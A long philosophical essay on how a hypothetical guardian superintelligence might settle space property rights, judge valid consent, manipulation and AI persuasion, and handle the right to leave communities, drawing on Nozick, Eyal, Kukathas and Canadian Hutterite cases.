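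International law doesn't settle the question for space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate celestial bodies. The signatories of the Artemis Accords, a set of principles promoted by the United States, affirm that extracting resources isn't inherently appropriation. A Stimson Center commentary objects that extraction implies some right of ownership, and notes that China and Russia haven't joined the Accords. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes another dispute, over whether the 1967 treaty binds private companies as well as states. The Moon Treaty is stricter and bars states, organisations and individuals from owning the Moon's surface or the resources in place, but few countries have ratified it. Dennis O'Brien, in *Beyond UNISPACE*, reads it as still allowing property rights in extracted resources. A guardian could adopt a rule of first use, equal shares, or shares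 based on what people own now.

Giving resources to whoever uses them first rewards effort. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021) estimated that stronger property rights and other government measures could double private investment in space within eight years, though the council was assessing the policies of the president it served. Over cosmic distances, the same incentive could be ruinous. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) warns that people might race to claim as much as possible, burning up much of it to send more and faster probes. It proposes placing a guardian aboard every probe that leaves the solar system to enforce property rights and limits on racing. The guardian could tell whether a colony was seizing someone else's star only if someone had already decided who owned it.

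Nozick restricts first use with a condition adapted from Locke. An appropriation is legitimate only if it leaves nobody worse off than if the thing had stayed open to all. Cohen replied that this comparison is too generous to whoever gets there first. Suppose Ana and Ben each gather ten baskets of fruit a year from an unowned field. Ben claims the field, organises the work, keeps 25 baskets and gives Ana 11. She is better off than before, so Ben has met the condition. But she could have claimed the field herself, or they could have run it together and had 18 baskets each. These alternatives don't count as losses to her, because the condition compares her wage only with the ten baskets she gathered when the field was unowned. Applied to galaxies, the condition would let the first fleet take almost everything if it left everyone else slightly richer than people who had never gone to space.

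Equal shares avoid that race. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, everyone receives an equal ticket to the resources of space and may sell it. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that wealthy people would buy the tickets, and that the distribution of wealth in the decade when AI arrived would become permanent. It compares the plan to Russia after the Soviet collapse, when citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within ten years. The stakes would be higher in space, because a galaxy's energy could keep minds running, and someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times longer than someone with one.

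A reader of *AI 2040* doubts that the sales would happen on that scale. Each ticket would be worth about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and there might not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of them. But a shortage of money could also make the tickets cheap, as it did in Russia, and people who needed cash would sell first. The critic of *AI 2040* would therefore ban selling the shares, as existing laws ban selling organs. The ban would protect equality, but a guardian that enforces only consent has no grounds to forbid a trade between two willing adults. The size of an equal share also depends on the number of people, which becomes a serious issue once people can copy themselves.

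Starting from present holdings has the practical advantage of making agreement easier, because the people with the most power to block it are often those who own the most. But there is little other reason to extend those holdings into space, since owning shares in a chip company does not earn anyone a galaxy. *On Owning Galaxies* also doubts that a vastly superhuman AI would respect human property, any more than we respect the claims dogs make by marking trees. A guardian built to respect property would be an exception, but its makers would still have to tell it which claims to respect.

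Neyman would postpone the question. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, he imagines a treaty from 1700 in which England gave the other powers its parts of Canada in return for the entire Milky Way outside the Earth. He thinks we should consider it void, because its signatories didn't speak for the people alive now and had no idea how much they were giving away. If Singapore bought a large part of the universe today and launched probes to settle it, his guardian would stop the probes. He says the guardian should open parts of space to claims over time, but he hasn't worked out how.

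One of Neyman's readers considers the ban unnecessary because foolish claims tend to lapse. Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Europe between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas, but they renegotiated it often and other countries almost completely ignored it. *Carving up the future* cites the same treaty as a warning. The two countries concluded it within 15 months of Columbus's return, without proper maps or agreement that he had found a new continent, and it is why Brazilians speak Portuguese. The reader is right about foolish claims, but they lapse because other people can defy them. Nobody could do that under a guardian that enforced agreements, so the ban matters much more in Neyman's world than it would have in 1700.

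The ban is not neutral, however, because it helps set the disagreement point, or fallback, that would replace war. One of Neyman's readers thought the powers would have to settle this point first. Suppose two powers use Nash's bargaining solution to divide 100 units of resources in space, and each values every unit equally. Each then gets its fallback plus half of what is left. If the fallback is first use, and the more advanced power would seize 70 units and its rival 10 while they wasted 20 on the race, the bargain gives them 80 and 20. If neither may claim anything until they agree, both fallbacks are zero and they get 50 each. The ban thus moves 30 units from the more advanced power to its rival.

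Without a guardian, the two powers would bargain under the threat of war. Suppose the leader expects this to yield 40 units and the rival expects 30, with the rest lost to the chance of fighting. The rival would then reject a guardian that allowed first use, which would leave it only 20 units, but both would accept one that barred early claims. A stronger leader who expected 60 units without a guardian would reject the ban, so neither rule would satisfy both powers, and they would have to agree on some unequal division before they built anything. Neyman hopes to leave the large decisions to a wiser generation, but governments are unlikely to give up their armies until they know roughly what share of space they will get.

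## When consent is valid

A guardian that knows whose body is whose must also recognise when the owner has given permission. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad's test case is a patient who agrees to let a surgeon remove a cancerous tumour. The scalpel cuts into her body as an attacker's knife would. A guardian that protected her body regardless of permission would stop the surgeon, and she could not overrule it. Critch's "boundary protocols" would have to let people open their boundaries by agreement.

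### What a protocol would have to record

Nir Eyal's *Informed Consent*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes consent as one person's agreement to another's doing something to her, under a certain description. A protocol therefore needs to specify at least the two parties and the description. Suppose Ana lets her surgeon remove a tumour from her left lung, and he finds a second one in the right. If she agreed to "remove the cancer", he may remove the second tumour too. If she agreed to "remove the tumour in the left lung", the same cut is a violation. Critch's measure of infiltration is the same in both cases, because it depends on what crosses Ana's skin, and the cases differ only in what she agreed to.

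Eyal imagines a surgeon who takes advantage of a patient's anaesthesia to try out an experimental procedure on her. This grossly violates her consent but doesn't obstruct anything she is doing, because she is unconscious. Critch's test is whether a person's own decision rule played a part in the crossing, but that rule stops running under anaesthesia, so the guardian would have to hold the surgeon to what Ana decided that morning.

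It would also have to know when that decision lapses. People in medical research may withdraw at any point, whatever they signed. But Ana can't withdraw while she is unconscious, and if she woke halfway through and told the surgeon to stop, stopping at once might kill her. So the protocol needs a rule for stopping safely. After the first cut, for example, withdrawal might mean that the surgeon closes the wound and does nothing more. Davidad complains that the current mathematics of boundaries uses a single clock for the whole world, and he would rather track which events can influence which. Consent is a good reason to do so. If Ana withdraws by text message at noon and the surgeon cuts a minute later, before any message could have reached him, it would be harsh to treat him as an attacker.

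People normally consent by an outward sign, such as a signature, or by not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe. A guardian that could read brains might look for willingness directly instead, but Ana would then lose the power to say no even when she feels willing. Yet the sign alone doesn't show whether she understood the operation or whether someone had threatened her, so the guardian would also need to know something about her state of mind. In medical ethics, consent is valid only if the patient is informed, competent and acting voluntarily, and a guardian would need a threshold for each condition.

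### How much a person must know

Eyal lists three legal standards for what a doctor must disclose. The professional standard requires disclosing what doctors customarily tell patients. The reasonable person standard requires disclosing what a reasonable patient would find relevant. The individual standard requires disclosing what the particular patient would find relevant given her own idea of a good life, even an unreasonable one. If a drug has a small chance of dulling the sense of smell, custom may not require the doctor to mention it and most patients may not care, but a perfumer would.

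The individual standard suits a guardian that takes no side on what matters in life, and a superintelligence could apply it better than any doctor. But it would have to know what each person cares about, and supporters of boundaries hoped a guardian wouldn't need to know that. The other standards require less knowledge of each person, but they let a profession, or whoever defines "reasonable", decide what people must be told.

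Telling people something doesn't ensure that they understand it. Many participants in drug trials don't realise that they might receive a placebo, or that the trial is meant to produce knowledge and may not help them. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if a person doesn't understand everything the other party ought to disclose. They begin with a hospital in Brooklyn where, in 1963, researchers injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. Hiding that information is different from explaining it to a patient who doesn't understand. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that a person must at least understand what she is authorising.

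This threshold is sensible when the parties have roughly equal abilities, but it works badly between Ana and a company that runs a superintelligence. The company could disclose everything in plain words in a ten-thousand-page contract. If the guardian required real understanding instead, it would have to forbid most of what a superintelligence could offer her. Some experiences can't be understood beforehand because they change what a person values, and living in a new kind of body would surely be one of them. Some philosophers think consent is still valid if the person knows how little she understands and chooses to go ahead. The guardian could adopt this view without forbidding everything new, but it would have to make sure Ana really knew how little she understood.

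States can also agree to things without knowing enough about them. Neyman rejects his imaginary treaty of 1700, which gave England the Milky Way, partly because the signatories could not give informed consent. Medical ethics is more lenient. A patient can validly agree to take a drug whose side effects are still unknown to science, and in 1700 nobody knew what a galaxy was worth. Neyman's argument is stronger in a world with a guardian, because the guardian may know what the signatories don't. If the guardian can see that the drug will blind Ana, the risk is no longer unknown to everyone, and the validity of her consent may depend on whether the guardian tells her.

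### Competence, and two kinds of mistake

Competence is the ability to make the decision at hand. People lose it by degrees, through drink, fever or dementia, so someone has to draw a line. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed requiring more ability for more dangerous choices. This seems sensible, but it can make Ana competent to accept an operation and not competent to refuse it, because refusing would kill her. The guardian would then need a view about which outcomes are bad for her. If it regards death as worse than a forced blood transfusion, it will examine a Jehovah's Witness's refusal more sceptically than another patient's acceptance, although the Witness may consider the transfusion worse.

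The same problem arises with any threshold. Suppose the guardian thinks Ana's consent is valid with probability p. It can make two mistakes. It can let the surgeon cut her without valid consent, at a cost L, or it can keep out a surgeon she validly invited, at a cost M. Letting him in has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)L < pM, or

p > L / (L + M)

If wrongly cutting Ana is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping the surgeon out, the guardian should be at least 90% sure before it lets him in. If the two mistakes are equally bad, 50% is enough. Better observation improves the estimate of p, but setting L and M requires comparing a violated body with a thwarted choice, and people with different ideals will compare them differently. Being strict doesn't avoid the problem, because stopping a surgeon Ana has invited also interferes with her.

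Wherever the guardian set the threshold for valid consent, it would have to judge people by human standards, because no adult is competent to decide anything important compared with a superintelligence.

### Threats and offers

Consent must also be voluntary. If a robber tells Ana "your money or your life" and she hands over her purse, she hasn't validly consented, even though she had a choice. If an employer says he'll pay her to work for him and she takes the job, her consent is usually valid. Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion shaped the modern debate about this difference. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, accounts since then have typically compared the other party's proposal with a baseline, which here means the person's situation beforehand. A threat would leave her worse off than the baseline if she refuses, and an offer would leave her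 better off than the baseline if she accepts.

Philosophers disagree about what the baseline should be. Nozick uses the normal and expected course of events. A course handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they would normally be but is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt would instead use what would happen without the person making the proposal.

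Suppose Ben is out in his boat and finds Ana drowning. He will pull her out only if she promises him her house. Without Ben she would drown, so by Frankfurt's test he is making an offer. But people normally expect a man in a boat to help, and by that standard he is threatening to leave her there. Most of us would say her promise doesn't bind her.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) distinguishes baselines that rest on what usually happens, on what the person expects, and on what she has a right to (the moral baseline). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* explains that he finds several of them useful and chooses according to what is at issue. A guardian must decide whether Ana's promise gives Ben a right to her house, which seems to call for the moral baseline. The guardian must then decide whether Ben owed her a rescue. Under a bare rule of non-interference he owed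 her nothing, so the guardian would treat the promise as voluntary and help him take possession of the house.

The dispute extends to ordinary work. *Coercive wage offers* (Zimmerman 1981) discusses a worker who must either take a badly paid job or starve. Nozick thought the employer doesn't coerce him, because the employer acts within his rights. Zimmerman points out that this makes coercion a moral concept, so it can't settle an argument about whether those rights are just. On his own account, an offer can be coercive if the person making it also keeps the other person from something better. Ben's job offer would be coercive if he had fenced off the land where Ana used to grow her food, but a stranger could make her the same offer without coercing her. This test needs no theory of who deserves what. But property always keeps somebody out, as Hale and Cohen insisted, so a guardian that applied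 the test would find coercion in a great many contracts.

The threat may also come from someone outside the agreement. Eyal mentions a patient who agrees to give up a kidney only because her family has coerced her. The surgeon has threatened no one, but he still shouldn't operate. To be sure Ana had signed a contract freely, the guardian would have to check whether her parents, her employer or the elders of her settlement had threatened her.

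### Extortion by a lawful act

People sometimes threaten to do things they have a right to do. In Neyman's example of extortion, the United States tells Muslim countries that it will draw pictures of Muhammad unless they sign a deal. Drawing such a picture crosses no one's boundary, so a guardian that enforced only non-interference would let any American do it.

The threat can still change the agreement substantially. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units and would each get nothing if the talks failed. Nash's solution gives them 50 each. Now suppose that if the talks fail, the United States will publish the drawings, which would cost it 1 unit and the Muslim countries 21. The fallbacks become −1 and −21, and the solution gives the United States 60 units and the Muslim countries 40, even though the threat is never carried out.

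The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a domestic version of this problem. Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith offers to change his habits for a fee. Michael Gorr accepted that his theory would count this offer as coercive, which seems unfair to Smith if he just likes television. It would matter whether Smith would watch even without the chance of a fee. If so, he is offering to give up something he enjoys, but if he bought the television to annoy Jones, he has created a nuisance in order to charge for removing it. The United States does much the same in Neyman's example.

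A guardian could therefore set each side's fallback at what it would do if it had no hope of influencing the other. A superintelligence might be good at predicting this, but a government could get round the rule by acquiring the right motive. If it subsidised satirists for ten years and came to enjoy their work, it could truthfully say that it would publish the drawings in any case. The rule would also forbid strikes and boycotts, since workers who had no hope of influencing their employer would stay at work. The designers would have to make exceptions based on which kinds of pressure they thought fair.

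### Influence that makes no threats

Ana might also agree to something because someone has manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Suppose Ben wants to buy Ana's house. His AI builds a detailed model of her and tests ten thousand letters on the model. It then sends her the one most likely to make her sell, and every sentence in that letter is true.

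If manipulation must bypass reason altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, the letter isn't manipulative, because Ana reads it and thinks it over. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a looser definition, in which manipulation is influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. Ana knows that Ben wants her house but not how his AI chose each word, so the letter probably is manipulative under their definition. It would no longer count as manipulative if Ben explained at the top how the AI wrote it, even if the explanation made no difference to her. The definition also misses guilt trips and nagging, which people easily notice.

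Trickery accounts of manipulation cover more than causing false beliefs. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, for example by getting the person to pay too much attention to something unimportant. Suppose the letter spends three paragraphs on the steep stairs where Ana's mother once fell. The letter is manipulative if the stairs are a minor matter, but not if they are the best reason to move. To tell which, the guardian would have to know how much the stairs ought to matter to Ana. Supporters of this approach also disagree about whether the manipulator must see the resulting belief, desire or emotion as faulty, which matters here because Ben may sincerely believe that Ana should sell.

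On the pressure account, a manipulator makes refusal uncomfortable without quite forcing anyone. For example, a doctor manipulates a patient by letting her know that he will be upset if she doesn't take the drug. Ben's letter makes it no harder for Ana to refuse, so it isn't manipulation on this account.

Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the trickery account fails where it matters most. He has proposed that people manipulate when they influence someone without caring whether their method reveals reasons to her. Ben's AI selected the letter only for its power to get a signature, so on this account the letter is manipulative even if it is full of good reasons. This is probably the easiest account for a guardian to apply, because the guardian can inspect what an AI was optimising, while human motives are harder to establish. It also covers an online platform whose software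 keeps whatever holds people's attention, although nobody set out to manipulate them. But the same letter would be innocent if a friend had written it to help Ana think. The guardian would therefore have to police where words came from, and a strict version would condemn a lot of advertising.

Even an honest surgeon can't avoid influencing his patients. He has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and there is some evidence that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive than when they hear that 10% die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this unavoidable influence doesn't justify choosing the more effective wording, as some people think it does. In its example, Jones can't avoid bumping into people on a packed subway car, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

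Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a precise definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would accept an approximate one to create a legal right against some forms of manipulation. That is reasonable for courts, because people can appeal their mistakes, but riskier for a guardian that no one can defy.

### What AI persuaders can already do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their support for a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion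 tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses.

In the first two experiments, the AIs moved opinion 13.9 points further than the control conversations did. The debaters moved it 6 points less than the AIs. After coaching, which included practice against the AI and a chance to see what it would have said, they still moved it 4.1 points less. In the third experiment, the canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved opinion 5.9 points less than the AI. In the fourth, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

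The AIs' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words after a minute and a half. The AIs did no better than the coached debaters when researchers held them to roughly human length and speed. The slower AIs made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive both humans and AIs were. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the claims were false.

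These results are a problem for all the accounts of manipulation, because much of what persuaded people looked like ordinary argument. A ban on false statements would remove some of the influence but still allow a large number of true ones.

But most of the effect faded. Among participants who replied when contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. There was no detectable effect on a second donation decision about four and a half months later. The participants were also paid volunteers who typed to strangers about policies or a single pound, and people may be harder to move when their own house is at stake. But the researchers told the AIs to persuade by supplying information, a milder method than searching for the letter that works best on Ana. The experiments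 therefore don't test Ben's letter or set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do.

### Three rules for persuasion

The guardian could ban targeted persuasion, which would stop Ben's letter. But the individual standard of disclosure requires the surgeon to tailor his explanation to Ana, so the ban would have to distinguish tailoring that helps her understand from tailoring that only gets her to agree. The guardian might manage this with AIs, whose objectives it can inspect. With people, the ban would also restrict courtship, which the philosopher Sarah Buss thinks often involves manipulation we wouldn't want to lose. A limit on length and speed would be less intrusive, and in the experiments it reduced the AIs' persuasiveness to that of coached debaters. But a superintelligence limited to 50 words would choose persuasive ones, and it could talk to everyone on Earth at once.

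Another possibility is to give each person an AI adviser. Neyman already expects people to have advisers much smarter than they are. Ana's could read the letter with her and point out what it omits, and nobody would have to be silenced. But the adviser would also be a powerful persuader, and Ana can check its claims no better than she can check Ben's. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even with equal access to such systems, influence could pass to the companies that build them and decide which positions they will argue for. If the guardian supplied the advisers, it would have a say in nearly every decision anyone made. If communities supplied them, Ana's would come from the elders. If she chose her own, she would have to do so without an adviser, while every supplier was trying to persuade her.

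Leaving speech free fits the rule of non-interference best, and its defenders can point out that the effects of persuasion faded quickly. But consent often takes effect at once. A temporary change in Ana's opinion of a policy does little harm, but if a conversation persuades her to sign away her house, she will still have lost it after the effect wears off.

The best arrangement may be to leave most speech free and delay decisions that people can't undo. Ana could sell a bicycle immediately, but a sale of her house, or a promise never to leave her community, would take effect only if she confirmed it some months later. The guardian wouldn't have to decide which influences were manipulative, although it would have to decide which choices were serious enough to delay. A delay doesn't help when an operation is urgent. It might also fail if Ben wrote to her every day, since the experiments didn't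 test whether repeated conversations keep the effect going. The guardian would probably have to limit his letters during the waiting period.

### Consent that nobody gave

If an ambulance crew finds Ana unconscious, it can't ask whether she wants treatment. Doctors often justify treatment in such cases by "presumed consent". Ana hasn't agreed to anything, so the phrase is accurate only if it means that she would agree if she could. That is often a reasonable assumption, because most people would agree and nothing suggests that she is an exception. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and a guardian that refused to recognise it would have to keep the ambulance crew away from her.

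Acting on hypothetical consent is much harder to justify when the person is awake and says no. Eyal describes a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he misunderstands a simple medical fact. He will be moderately disabled without the operation, and there is no time to convince him. He would agree if he were better informed, but medical practice still forbids the doctors to strap him down and operate. Julian Savulescu and Joel Feinberg have defended using force in somewhat similar cases, on the grounds that such a choice isn't fully rational or voluntary. David Enoch has explored another sense of autonomy, in which a person has the final say over certain matters even if he is misinformed.

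In current medical practice, a patient's consent is valid only if he has been informed, but his refusal usually counts even if he hasn't. This rule suits a guardian whose job is to stop others from crossing a person's boundaries without permission.

Without this difference, the guardian could do almost anything. It might predict that Ana would leave her settlement if she knew more, and carry her out despite her protests. It would then be acting like the advocates in Roko's ELYSIUM, which work out what people would want after more thought, and its makers would again have to specify what is good for her. The guardian also can't rely on predicting that she would be glad afterwards, because an intervention that changes what a person values can make her glad of almost anything, just as a designer could build a mind that agrees to whatever he plans for it.

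Becoming "better informed" also doesn't lead a person to a single answer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the same policies gained more or less support depending on who argued for them and how many claims they made. Ana might learn a hundred true things about her settlement from the elders, or a hundred different true things from people who had left, and come to opposite conclusions. To predict what she would agree to if she were better informed, the guardian would have to choose which of these conversations to imagine.

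Hypothetical agreement is easier to defend when it is used as Neyman suggests, with a simulated panel for unclear cases. No real panel would be asked to approve the result, but the states would have consented to the method when they signed the treaty. A person could similarly name in advance who should decide for her if she falls ill.

Outside such arrangements, the guardian should probably act on hypothetical consent only when it can't ask the person, she hasn't already refused, and waiting would do serious harm. The patient who misunderstands his operation doesn't meet the first two conditions, because he can be asked and has already refused. A superintelligence could probably explain his mistake in the time available, which his doctors couldn't, but it would also be the most persuasive speaker he had ever met. It could limit its influence by correcting that one fact and saying nothing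 more. If he still refused, it would have to stop the surgeon from operating.

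## The right to leave

A member of a community can't refuse its laws just by saying no, as a patient can refuse an operation. In the plural-community designs, the guardian allows even harsh local laws because the members have supposedly agreed to them. The founders may have signed a charter, but most later members sign nothing, because they grow up in the community or already live there when its rules change. Supporters therefore treat staying as a form of consent, so if Ana is free to leave her settlement and doesn't, they take her to have accepted the elders' rules.

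The right to leave lets Ana get out, but it also gives the guardian a reason not to help anyone who stays. Green (1998), in *Rights of Exit*, observes that churches, universities, clubs and families impose rules on their members that would be obviously unjust if a state imposed them on its citizens. Members who complain may be told to "love it or leave it".

### Whether staying is a kind of consent

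In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates explains why he won't escape from prison to avoid execution. He imagines the laws of Athens telling him that he has had seventy years to leave, that any citizen who dislikes them may take his property and go, and that he agreed to obey them by staying. John Locke argued similarly in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a government's territory, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly consents to its laws. As Green notes, Locke held that this consent lasts only as long as the person enjoys those benefits. A landowner who gives up his land may join another commonwealth or help to found one in an empty place.

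David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages has no free choice about leaving his country. He compared this to claiming that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off.

A guardian could bring a boat alongside so that Hume's passenger could leave safely, but the passenger might stay because his cabin is comfortable and his friends are on board. He would be choosing the ship over the boat, not giving the captain permission to flog him. Similarly, Ana may love her settlement's prayers but hate its rule that a wife needs her husband's permission to work. If leaving is her only way to object, she can't reject the rule without giving up the prayers too.

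The philosopher A. John Simmons set out conditions under which silence expresses consent. If a chairman proposes moving next week's meeting to Tuesday and asks for objections, silence counts as agreement because everyone knows what it means, has time to speak and loses little by objecting. Living somewhere rarely meets these conditions. A guardian could meet some of them by asking every adult once a year whether she wants to remain, and offering passage to anyone who doesn't. Ana would then know what her answer meant, but she would still lose her home if she said no.

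### How the cost of leaving changes the choice

Suppose life in the settlement is worth 4 to Ana and life elsewhere would be worth 7, but by leaving she would forfeit property worth 3 and lose ties to family and friends worth 2. No one would stop her from going, so she has formal exit. But leaving would give her 7 − 3 − 2 = 2, which is less than 4, so she stays. If the settlement returned her property, leaving would give her 7 − 2 = 5, and she would go, even though her opinion of the elders' rules would be the same.

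More generally, she stays as long as

h ≥ e − c

where h is the value of life at home, e the value of life elsewhere and c the cost of leaving. An observer who sees her stay learns only that this condition holds. The formula also gives the worst treatment the elders can get away with. When leaving costs 5, they can reduce the value of her life at home from 4 to 2 before she has a reason to go. When it costs 2, they must raise it to 5 to keep her.

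False beliefs can keep her from leaving as effectively as the loss of her property can. Suppose she would get her property back, but the elders' stories about the outside world have led her to think life there is equally likely to be worth 3 or 7. She expects it to be worth 5, subtracts 2 for the ties she would lose, and stays, although she would leave if she knew the truth.

The practical ability to leave is therefore a matter of degree. Anyone who has friends loses something by moving away from them, so a guardian can't require that leaving involve no loss before it treats people as free to go. It would have to decide which losses are too great, or which kinds of loss a community may impose.

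### Kukathas and his critics

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that formal exit is enough. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a society of many communities, each sovereign over its own way of life, in which people are free to associate with one another and to stop doing so. As Baccarini and Perhat (2021) explain in *Living According to Conscience*, he regards conscience as the most important human motive. A state that imposed equality on a hierarchical religious community would make the community's members live in a way they can't in good conscience accept. He therefore holds that outsiders must leave the community alone, provided it doesn't enslave people or physically stop them from leaving.

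Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, contrasts Kukathas's view with that of another political philosopher, Will Kymlicka. Kymlicka bases toleration on a deeper commitment to individual autonomy, so he thinks a state needn't tolerate a group that denies girls an education. Kukathas treats toleration as more basic than autonomy. His position suits a guardian with few duties, though he didn't have one in mind. No single authority controls the archipelago he describes, and he distrusts states that decide what is morally right for everyone.

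Kukathas gives the example of Fatima, a wife and mother who has accepted her role in her village and doesn't want to live anywhere else. He considers her free even if she doesn't know that she could leave, because she hasn't rejected her life and nobody would stop her from leaving. Baccarini and Perhat reply with the example of Meliha, who lives in a similar village and is miserable. She thinks its treatment of women is outrageous, but she doesn't know that any other kind of community exists. By Kukathas's test, she is as free as Fatima. Even if she learned about the alternatives and left, she would probably die on the journey, and if she survived, she would lack the skills to support herself. Baccarini and Perhat compare her remaining freedom to the freedom Jean-Paul Sartre attributed to prisoners, who can always choose how to respond to imprisonment.

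Kukathas answers that every choice means giving something up. An employer who raises Ana's wages makes it more expensive for her to quit, and nobody thinks the employer has done anything wrong. But a raise makes staying better. If the elders likewise improved life in the settlement from 4 to 6, Ana would stay even if she could take her property with her, and she would be better off. Making her forfeit her property if she leaves also keeps her there, but only by making leaving worse.

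In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin objects that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. In many patriarchal communities, girls marry early, receive less schooling than boys and learn to see themselves as subordinate. They also have less power to change the rules from within, because they can't credibly threaten to leave. Okin had already complained in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998) that defenders of group rights overlook the home, where much of this happens. In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh reports her view that many of these practices are too subtle for the law to catch.

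Okin's main example in the earlier article complicates her general claim. She discusses ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, whose boys learn almost no secular subjects except elementary arithmetic and so are ill prepared for any life but religious study. The girls receive a broader education because the community expects them to support scholarly husbands. A woman there may have better job skills than her brother and still find it harder to leave because she has six children, so schooling alone wouldn't give her effective exit.

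Green asks whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that the group's members need no right except the right to leave. Hardly anyone thinks a government may jail its critics because they could have emigrated. Someone who loses her family, faith and livelihood at once by leaving a group may lose more than an emigrant does, so it isn't obvious why a group's elders should be able to use that excuse when a government can't. Green also notes that Kukathas would forbid communities to treat their members cruelly, and finds this hard to justify if the freedom to leave is supposed to be enough. Kukathas later conceded that physical oppression of women could continue in his archipelago. That is more consistent, but it means he lets the right to leave excuse even physical oppression.

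Brian Barry, in *Culture and Equality* (2001), sorts the losses people suffer when they leave a group by their source. An excommunicated Catholic loses the sacraments, and no government can give them back. Her old friends may stop visiting, which is their right. But if church members get her employer to dismiss her, they exceed their rights, and the state should protect her. A guardian could use this classification without deciding how much suffering is too much, but it would still need to know what everyone's rights are.

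Baccarini and Perhat would go further and have the state make sure that people who leave can live decently elsewhere. Kukathas's supporters can object that cultures disagree about what a decent life is. Baccarini and Perhat reply by quoting Barry's observation that throughout recorded history, people acting out of revenge or hatred have done much the same things to one another, including causing pain, hunger and imprisonment. They also repeat his story of the Indian goddess Sittala Devi, who protected people from smallpox and lost her purpose when vaccination succeeded. Some critics regretted the loss to the culture, but her worshippers had prayed to her because they wanted to be healthy. The argument is convincing about smallpox, but a guardian couldn't use it to decide whether Ana needs algebra, a paid job or a husband before her life elsewhere counts as decent.

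Kukathas also replies that respect for freedom of conscience must include letting people reject it as a value. The elders may sincerely believe that helping Ana to leave means helping her to sin. He would settle such conflicts by separating the two sides, but he admits that no fundamental right can fix the terms, because they disagree about what is right. Baccarini and Perhat answer that the elders are claiming a right to decide how Ana lives, not just how they live themselves. If conscience gave them that right, it would also entitle one community to suppress the sins of another. But someone still has to set the terms of separation, and in Canada the courts have done so.

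### Leaving with nothing

Hutterites are Christians who farm in colonies and own no private property. Esau, in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes*, describes how a colony in Manitoba expelled several members after they joined the Radio Church of God. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the expulsion and denied them any share of the colony's assets. Members who choose to leave also take nothing but their skills, unless the colony makes them a gift. In a later tax case, the Canadian judge Thurlow applied *Hofer* and held that members of a colony were entitled to subsistence but not to the profits of its farm.

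One judge in *Hofer*, Louis-Philippe Pigeon, dissented. He thought that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that a church may not make rules that deprive its members of that freedom. Locke's *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) supports him. Locke allowed churches to expel people but not to take their worldly goods. He said that refusing someone communion does him no civil injury, because other people paid for the bread and wine. The expelled Hutterites, however, had helped to pay for everything their colony owned.

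The colony also had a reasonable case. Hutterites join the church by adult baptism, and common ownership is part of the faith they accept. If every member could withdraw a share, the colony would resemble a company with shareholders. Large payments could also destroy the colony. Suppose 100 people own assets worth $10 million, of which $1 million is cash. The first ten to leave can each take $100,000, but the colony must sell land to pay the eleventh. Anyone who expects others to leave therefore has a reason to leave first, as depositors do in a bank run.

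Fair procedures don't solve the problem. In 1992, the Supreme Court overturned another colony's expulsion of several members because the colony hadn't given them proper notice. The colony then did so and expelled them again. A Manitoba court upheld the new expulsions, and people who had lived there all their lives got nothing.

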